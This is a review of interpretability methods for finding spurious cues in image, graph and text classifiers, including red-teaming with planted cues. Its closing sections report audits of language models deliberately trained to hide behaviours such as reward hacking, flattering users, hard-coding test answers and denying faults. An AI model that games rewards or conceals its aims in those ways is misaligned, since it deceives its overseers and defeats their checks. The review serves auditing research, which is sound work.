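The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If six heatmaps form two separate triangles, for example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second value indicates two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the first eigenvalues are only close to zero. A clear jump still suggests how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes, so an auditor can start with the classes that have the clearest jumps.

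The number of links per heatmap, k, limits how rare a cue can be and still produce a separate group. In a class of 1,000 X-rays, k would be about 7 (using the natural logarithm). If ten of the X-rays have a tag that the model relies on, their heatmaps can link only to one another and form a separate group. If only five have it, each of their heatmaps has just four others to link to within the group, so its remaining links must go outside and the group can't separate completely. Even with this limit, the method compares well with random inspection, which took roughly 750 heatmaps in the earlier calculation for a cue in 1% of images.

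### What the search found

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images fell into four groups. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The remaining two marked the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The groups seem to reflect what the classifier used, since neither the photographs themselves nor the neural network's heatmaps produced a separate group for the tag. This is encouraging because, in the cat and dog experiments, LRP marked a watermark whether or not the network relied on it. The comparison is imperfect because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP settings for the two classifiers.

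The software had no information about the tag, but the researchers had already found it by looking through individual heatmaps. The horse example therefore doesn't show that someone unaware of the tag would have understood the groups.

A second result comes closer to showing that SpRAy can reveal a cue the researchers did not know about. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had extended the shorter sides of each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, the added strips are mostly plain blue. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing anything wrong with these strips. SpRAy then showed clear jumps in the eigenvalues for aeroplanes, which suggest that the heatmaps form distinct groups, and the heatmaps in one group highlighted the strips. Changing how the photographs were extended changed the network's output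 considerably, which confirmed that it used the strips.

SpRAy led the researchers to a cue they had not suspected. It spared them from having to choose the right class or photograph, but they still had to look at a group of heatmaps and realise that colour along the edge of an aeroplane photograph was odd. They were experts in attribution who had developed the method, so other people might do worse. One discovery also doesn't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many cues the search missed.

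A hurdle is reasonable evidence that a horse is nearby, even though it isn't part of the horse. SpRAy separates the heatmaps that highlight hurdles from the others, but a person has to decide whether the classifier should use hurdles.

An ordinary group can also show a problem. If the tag were on every horse photograph, all the heatmaps might form one large group that doesn't stand out, and the auditor would find the tag only if she inspected the ordinary groups too.

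### Why a fixed tag is easier to group than a moving tag or blur

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so two heatmaps count as similar only if they mark the same places. This works for a tag that is always in the same corner. The copyright tag appeared in only a few typical positions but still produced two groups instead of one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the tag's position varies between images. A heatmap that marks the tag has its whole score of 1 in a single cell of the grid, while one that marks a horse has the same total spread evenly over 50 cells. The squared distance between two heatmaps is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells.

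| Pair of heatmaps | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Tag and tag, same cell | 0 |
| Tag and tag, different cells | 2 |
| Tag and horse, no shared cells | 1.02 |
| Horse and horse, no shared cells | 0.04 |

Two heatmaps that mark the tag in different cells are further from each other than either is from the heatmap of a horse. The software will therefore link both to horses, and no tag group will appear, even though every heatmap marks the tag perfectly. Larger cells would make the comparison less sensitive to small movements of the tag, but they would also mix the tag's score with that of whatever is next to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results for the Pascal classes with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

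For background blur, a correct heatmap would mark everything except the animal, so its shape would depend on where the animal is. The software might then sort the photographs by the animal's position rather than by the blur.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a possible remedy, which is to have SpRAy group attribution scores from a deeper layer of the network, where separate channels often respond to separate concepts such as a texture or a colour cast. Two images can then count as similar because the same concept mattered in both, even if it appeared in different places or covered the whole picture. But people can't read these scores as a heatmap, so the auditor would see a group of images and have to work out what they have in common, which is fairly easy for a colour and harder for slight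 blur.

In the original method, researchers read the number of groups from the eigenvalues by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by also using the eigenvectors to draw a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together, so a person can look for clusters directly.

### Searches for cues the researchers had chosen

Delzer and Bender show such a map for handwritten digits. Half of the zeros are red, and all other digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros form two clusters, one for zeros that the model recognises by colour and one for zeros it recognises by shape. SpRAy can therefore separate a planted cue that has no fixed position. This is an easy case, because half of the class is coloured, and anyone who looks at the images can see the colour.

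Their main experiments are harder. The cues include the brightness of a background, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, the colour cast that distinguishes tissue images from two hospitals, and, in a dataset for recognising blond hair, whether the person is a man or a woman. Most of the datasets have only 1,000 images for training and validation. In one version, 98% of each class follows the spurious pattern, which leaves ten exceptions among 500 images.

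Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex cues and with such severe imbalance. They expected it to struggle with gender, because a model can infer gender from many smaller features, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin. Heatmaps that mark different combinations of these features don't fall into clear groups.

The imbalance result is less discouraging for an auditor who only wants to discover the watermark. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label which images contain the watermark, because several methods for correcting a model require these labels. Labeling means separating the ten exceptions from the other 490 images. The auditor could succeed without finding the exceptions, as long as the heatmaps of the 490 mark the watermark and she asks why.

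Delzer and Bender chose the cues themselves, so their experiments also can't show how often someone who didn't know about the cues would ask about them. There seems to be no published test of SpRAy in which one person planted a cue and another, who didn't know about it, searched the groups of heatmaps.

### Features that mean the same thing in every input

Position causes less trouble when each feature has a fixed identity. A corner pixel doesn't have one, since it may show a tag in one photograph and grass in the next. The word "policy" is the same feature in every scientific paper, so software can average its scores over many papers without first grouping the papers.

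*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other, using the features of each item and its neighbours. GRAFT ranks features for each class. It first selects ten items from the class, starting with the one closest to the class's centre in the network's internal representation and repeatedly adding the one furthest from those already chosen. It then computes Integrated Gradients for the ten items and averages the absolute values. A language model turns the 15 highest-scoring features into a short description of the class.

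To test GRAFT, Sahoo and Mishra planted a feature that was present in 95% of the items in one class and 5% of the items in the others. They trained a new network on the altered data and counted the search as successful if the feature appeared among the top 20 for that class. Across 11 pairs of dataset and network type, the planted feature came first in nine, second in one and third in one. The datasets have at least 500 features each, so a random ranking would put the planted feature in the top 20 at most about 4% of the time.

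Sahoo and Mishra concede that simply counting the most frequent features in the class would also have found the planted one. They argue that GRAFT adds evidence that the network uses it. This is plausible, but they didn't test GRAFT on a network that was trained on data containing the feature but doesn't use it, so the test can't show how often GRAFT would wrongly flag such a feature.

The planted feature also had a frequency of 95%, so nearly all of the ten items would normally have it. If a cue appeared in 1% of the class, ten random items would include it only about 10% of the time. GRAFT may do better than random sampling because it selects items that differ from one another, and a cue that strongly affects the network could make an item stand out. But ten items is still a small sample, and the auditor may need more to find rare cues.

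With GRAFT, an auditor doesn't have to pick an item to explain or compare many explanations by eye. A person must still recognize the spurious cues, and Sahoo and Mishra advise flagging any important feature with no clear connection to the class. This is hard if the dataset identifies its words only by number. Even when the words are available, GRAFT's list of important features can mislead, because it changes when the network is retrained. On CiteSeer, a collection of computer science papers, two training runs of one type of network shared on average only about four of their top 20 features. An odd word on one list may therefore be an accident of training, although the auditor would still want to know if the network she plans to use relies on it.

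The language model's description could even make a planted feature harder to recognize. The model is told to describe "the key themes suggested by the top features", and a planted feature may not fit any theme. An auditor who reads only the description will miss the feature if the description omits it, so inspecting the ranked list is safer. People rated the descriptions highly for accuracy and usefulness, but they were not looking for planted features.

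### Words that matter in only one dataset

Comparing lists of high-scoring words from different datasets might help an auditor recognise an ordinary word such as "cinematic" as a spurious cue, which a better ranking can't do. If a classifier of positive and negative reviews gives "superb" a high score for films, books and restaurants, the word probably expresses an opinion. But a word like "cinematic" that scores highly in one collection of film reviews and not in another may be predictive only because of how the first collection was compiled.

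In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a method that, according to *UNMASK*, automates the discovery of spurious cues by comparing word attributions across datasets. Of the methods in this section, it helps most with recognition, because the comparison can suggest that a word is spurious even if the word looks reasonable to a reader.

The comparison works only if the cue is missing from at least one of the datasets. *UNMASK* argues that this is rarely true when the datasets share a procedure for collecting labels. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it. If the writers often created contradictions by adding a negative word, another dataset made the same way will probably contain the same pattern. "Never" would then score highly in both, and the comparison would make it look trustworthy.

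The reverse error is also possible, because a word can matter in only one dataset for a good reason, as "blurry" might in camera reviews. The investigator has to choose datasets that are similar enough for the same words to be useful, but different enough not to share the same spurious cues. The engineer with the knee X-rays could sensibly compare them with X-rays from a second hospital, unless that hospital uses the same kind of tag.

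### Starting from a mistake on an image without the cue

These searches all work only if some of the explained inputs contain the cue, and a misclassified test image may not. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* deals with this by making heatmaps of the training images. The influence ranking in the 2022 X-ray study also identified training images, but it required the test image to contain the cue.

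The method first scores how much each training image affects the prediction for the test image:

S = cos(g_test, g_train)

Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the error on the two images with respect to the model's weights. If they point in nearly the same direction, S is close to 1, and a training step that reduces the error on one image should also reduce it on the other. The method then calculates how much S would change with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heatmap of the parts responsible for the influence. SmoothGrad makes this heatmap easier to read.

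In the earlier example, the planted patch that Grad-CAM couldn't show was a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network had misclassified a sheep without the square as a cow. The new method identified sheep with the red square as the most influential training images, and its heatmap of one of them marked the square strongly.

The heatmap is more informative than the ranking in this result. If the researchers added the square to every sheep image, as their description suggests, any influential sheep image would contain it, and an auditor could have found it by opening a few training images. The ranking would be more useful if the cue appeared in only some of the sheep images.

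In a second experiment, the researchers varied this share by training networks on dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dogs. As the share increased, the networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the strongest pixels in the heatmaps of harmful training images fell on the patch. This suggests that the heatmaps track how much the network relies on the cue. But this is a known-cue test, because the researchers used the patch's position to score the heatmaps. The ships they tested also contained the patch, so an ordinary heatmap could have marked it too.

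One experiment gives better evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to the model in general. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels in an influential image, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network for one step on the altered image. The error on the test image fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%.

With this method, the test image does not need to contain the cue, and the auditor has a natural place to start. She still has to choose a mistake that the cue helps to explain and recognise that the marked region is spurious. She also needs the training data. The engineer received a finished network, so she would have to ask its developers for the X-rays they used, which a hospital might not be allowed to share.

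## Methods that propose the cue instead of explaining a given input

If none of the X-rays the engineer inspects has a hospital tag, their heatmaps can at best mark where a tag would be, even if she groups thousands of them. Some methods avoid this problem by starting from a given model output and proposing a cue that might produce it. The investigator then runs a counterfactual test on that cue. These methods help the investigator think of the cue, which is the hardest step when it is unknown.

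### A classifier with twelve planted cues

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested attribution alongside one of these alternatives in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and planted twelve cues, each paired with a randomly chosen class.

| Kind of cue | Example | How often a cue produces its class |
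|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted at a random position (four cues) | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Visual style applied to the whole picture (four cues) | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that is naturally in the photograph (four cues) | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The last column measures reliance much as the spurious score does. The network uses the four objects only some of the time, so the test covers the partial reliance that Adebayo and colleagues left out. Each patch and style appeared in only about one training image in 3,000, so an auditor who drew training images at random would need about 9,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a particular patch.

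For the attribution test, Casper and colleagues removed this obstacle by using 100 photographs that already contained a patch. They ran 16 attribution methods on the photographs and correlated each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the patch. For comparison, they did the same with a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. They also repeated the test on VGG-19, an older network.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one small area of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. The input gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The other ten methods, including Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP, did not. This agrees with the cat and dog experiments, where heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge filter.

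Five of the six methods that alter the image beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten that use gradients did, a pattern the paper doesn't comment on. Hiding part of an image and recording the effect is a small counterfactual test of that part, which may explain the advantage. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so it may miss some cues.

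Like Attr%, the correlations may understate what a viewer would notice. Each patch covers about 8% of the photograph. If a heatmap marked a quarter of the patch, such as the smiley's eyes and mouth, and nothing else, its correlation with the ideal heatmap would be only 0.48, yet almost everyone would notice the marked area. The comparison with the edge detector is more informative because the same problem affects the edge detector's correlations.

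### Searching for an image that produces the class

Feature synthesis doesn't need a photograph with the cue. The investigator chooses a class c, and software searches for a patch d that pushes ordinary photographs towards that class:

best patch = the d that maximises the average of s_c(x with d added) over many photographs x

Here s_c is the network's score for class c. In the simplest version, the search starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises s_c. This is the opposite direction from the spurious score, which starts from a known cue.

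A search for patches that make a network answer "bullfrog" can easily return a picture of a bullfrog, since that is the surest way to get the answer. Some methods therefore penalise patches that resemble the class. The problem would be harder for the engineer, because a search for patches that make her model answer "severe arthritis" might return narrowed joints as well as tags, and she would have to tell the medical signs from the spurious ones.

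Patches made of freely chosen pixels can be hard to recognise. To get more natural pictures, some methods adjust the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels. Another method, SNAFUE, starts with synthesised patches and searches about 265,000 pieces of real photographs for ones that have a similar effect inside the network.

Casper and colleagues tested whether images from nine synthesis methods helped people identify planted cues. For each cue, participants saw images from one method and chose the cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods. With the best single method, 49% of answers were correct, as Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) later reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. If everyone who didn't recognise the cue guessed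 at random, about 42% recognised it. The group that saw all the images did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. No method reliably helped people find the style cues, which affect the whole picture, as blur and sepia do.

The 2023 paper concludes that synthesis outperforms heatmaps even though it needs no images of the cue. However, the two tests used different measures. People judged the synthesised images but not the heatmaps, and in the husky experiment LIME's explanations led nearly everyone to notice the snow. Multiple choice is also easier than an audit, because the right answer is among the options.

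### Four cues that the organisers kept secret

The 2024 competition came closer to testing for unknown cues. The organisers had planted four more cues in the same network and challenged entrants to name them by any means. The entrants apparently knew which class each cue produced and that the cue was an everyday object, but they had no list of options. Five entries between them got 15 of 20 guesses right, and two named all four cues: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is impressive because the network responded to these cues only 18% to 40% of the time.

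Both entries that found all four cues compared the altered network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that needs only a concept's name instead of example images. It took a list of concepts from a language model, measured how sensitive each network was to them, and kept the concepts that mattered more to the altered network than to the clean one. The engineer has no clean version of her model. She also doesn't know whether there is anything to find, whereas the entrants knew there were four cues.

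Synthesis has also revealed cues that nobody planted. A SNAFUE search across all 1,000 classes of another network found that adding a patch showing a cat to a photograph of an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton, presumably because cats often sit in boxes in the training photographs. Adding a patch showing a young child to a photograph of a tandem bicycle could make the network classify it as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the data. A person still had to look at the patches and work out what they had in common, but didn't have to suspect the cue beforehand.

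### Rules that a language model writes

For text, *UNMASK* has a language model propose cues as rules that a computer can run. Its main test uses MNLI, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and contradiction, but its tables give that figure for a rule covering 21 negation words, including "never". The table here shows the whole procedure for the 21-word rule.

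| Stage | What happens | Rules left | The negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | GPT-4o reads sentence pairs without their labels and writes rules for patterns it sees | 625 | Is true if the second sentence contains "never", "no", "not" or any of 18 other negation words |
| Cleaning | Software merges duplicates, and language models repair faulty rules | 172 | Remains |
| Statistics | Software keeps rules that predict a label, both in the main sample and in examples held back | 10 | Predicts "contradiction" with an odds ratio of 2.86 |
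| Screening | The researchers check whether the pattern goes with wrong answers of the predicted kind | 10 | Passes |
| Editing | GPT-4o removes the pattern but keeps the true label, and the researchers measure the change in the classifier's answer | 9 for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa | Passes for both |

RoBERTa is a relative of BERT that had more thorough training. The odds ratio compares how common negation is in contradictions and in other pairs. In the sample, 31.6% of contradictions have a negation word in the second sentence, and the paper's figures imply that about 14% of the other pairs do:

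(0.316 / 0.684) / (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 2.8

The editing stage then tests whether a classifier uses this pattern. In an invented example, the first sentence is "The museum opens at nine every day" and the second is "The museum never opens before noon". GPT-4o could change the second to "The museum opens only in the afternoon", which still contradicts the first but has no negation word. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model judges the label without being told what it should be. A classifier that responds to the meaning should hardly change its answer. Across edits of 421 sentence pairs, the probability that BERT gave to "contradiction" fell by about 8 percentage points on average. RoBERTa's also fell, by more than chance would explain.

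Some of this drop may come from imperfect edits. A reviewer checked 50 accepted edits on MNLI and found that five had weakened the original meaning, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If one edit in ten lowered the probability of contradiction by 40 points this way, and the others had no effect, the average would fall by 4 points, or half the observed drop. But RoBERTa's answers barely changed when GPT-4o removed three other patterns associated with contradiction, so flawed edits probably don't explain the whole effect. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them all at once, so the drop is an upper limit on what the negation rule contributes.

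The one rule that failed for both classifiers looks for "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio of about 10 was the highest of the ten rules, and *UNMASK* takes its failure as evidence that a strong pattern in the data need not affect the model. That claim is true in general, but this rule is a weak example of it. BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as with the negation rule, and only 27 sentence pairs were available, too few to rule out chance.

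### What the edits can and cannot settle

The statistics selected ten rules for each of two film-review datasets, all based on words such as "superb" and "terrible". The researchers had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 on BERT, and none passed. When GPT-4o removed "terrible" but kept the review negative, BERT still classified it as negative.

This is useful for an ordinary-looking word such as "cinematic". If an editor removes "cinematic" without making a review less positive, and the classifier's probability for "positive" falls, the word had more influence than it should. The same test would not flag "superb" if the classifier also recognised other praise. The film reviews contained no planted cue, so they show that the method can avoid false alarms but not that it would detect "cinematic".

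The edits can't always show whether a rule describes a spurious cue, so a person must still decide. The researchers also tested classifiers of toxic comments, and all ten selected rules passed. Six of them concern words for religious, racial or other identity groups, which a fair classifier shouldn't treat as toxic. But the largest effect came from a rule about insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which many people would consider a good reason to call a comment toxic. Ten readable rules are still much easier to judge than hundreds of heatmaps.

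A more basic limit is that the language model has to express the cue as a rule. *UNMASK* can find cues based on words, length, punctuation and overlap between sentences, but not a topic or writing style that no simple rule captures. When the researchers applied the method's first stages to data on people's preferences among chatbot answers, one subset produced 95 candidate rules, and none passed the statistical tests. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether that subset had no surface patterns or had patterns the rules couldn't express.

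Rare cues are also hard to find. GPT-4o reads 40 examples at a time and is told to look for patterns that appear in at least a few of them. An actor's name in 0.3% of reviews, which was enough to damage GPT-2's accuracy badly, would have only about a 3% chance of appearing three times in even one of the 125 batches.

The MNLI result may also make the method look better at discovery than it is. Researchers had published the negation and word-overlap patterns years before, and GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of them. A fairer test would be to plant an unfamiliar cue and check whether the language model proposes it.

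### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Researchers have run blind audits on large language models, but these mostly look for a planted behaviour instead of a spurious cue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. This shows that a blind audit can succeed, but four teams and one model give little evidence of how often.

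Sheshadri and colleagues made such audits repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and further training made the models less likely to admit it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

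| Additional tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent has begun, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
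| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent also tried tools that read a model's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features with short descriptions, the logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict, and activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but gave little or no benefit on the others. None of the agent's tools scored the parts of a prompt by their importance to the output, so *AuditBench* does not test input attribution.

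One of its behaviours resembles reliance on a cue. Some models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated other users normally. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered this. An attribution method would have required a conversation that mentioned Anthropic, and the agent had no reason to start one. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model supplied the cue itself, as in feature synthesis, by producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

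The agent had the same difficulty as people who look at heatmaps. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. In other audits, pushing a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. *AuditBench* has no clean models among its targets, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have wrongly reported a fault in one.

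### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A tool that reveals planted behaviour might be less useful for behaviour that arises by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in replies to real users' prompts. A language model picks out something unexpected in another model's replies, and an agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. Like attribution, this method starts from a given prompt. In one case, the language model Gemma misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, because the code didn't treat the parameters as a maximum and minimum.

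Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such edits to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Another agent had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions compared with reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour.

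The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences produced an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. An attribution score at least connects part of a prompt to the output. Karvonen and colleagues did not test an attribution method, though a gradient-based one would probably have met their condition that a tool may read from the model but not alter its input.
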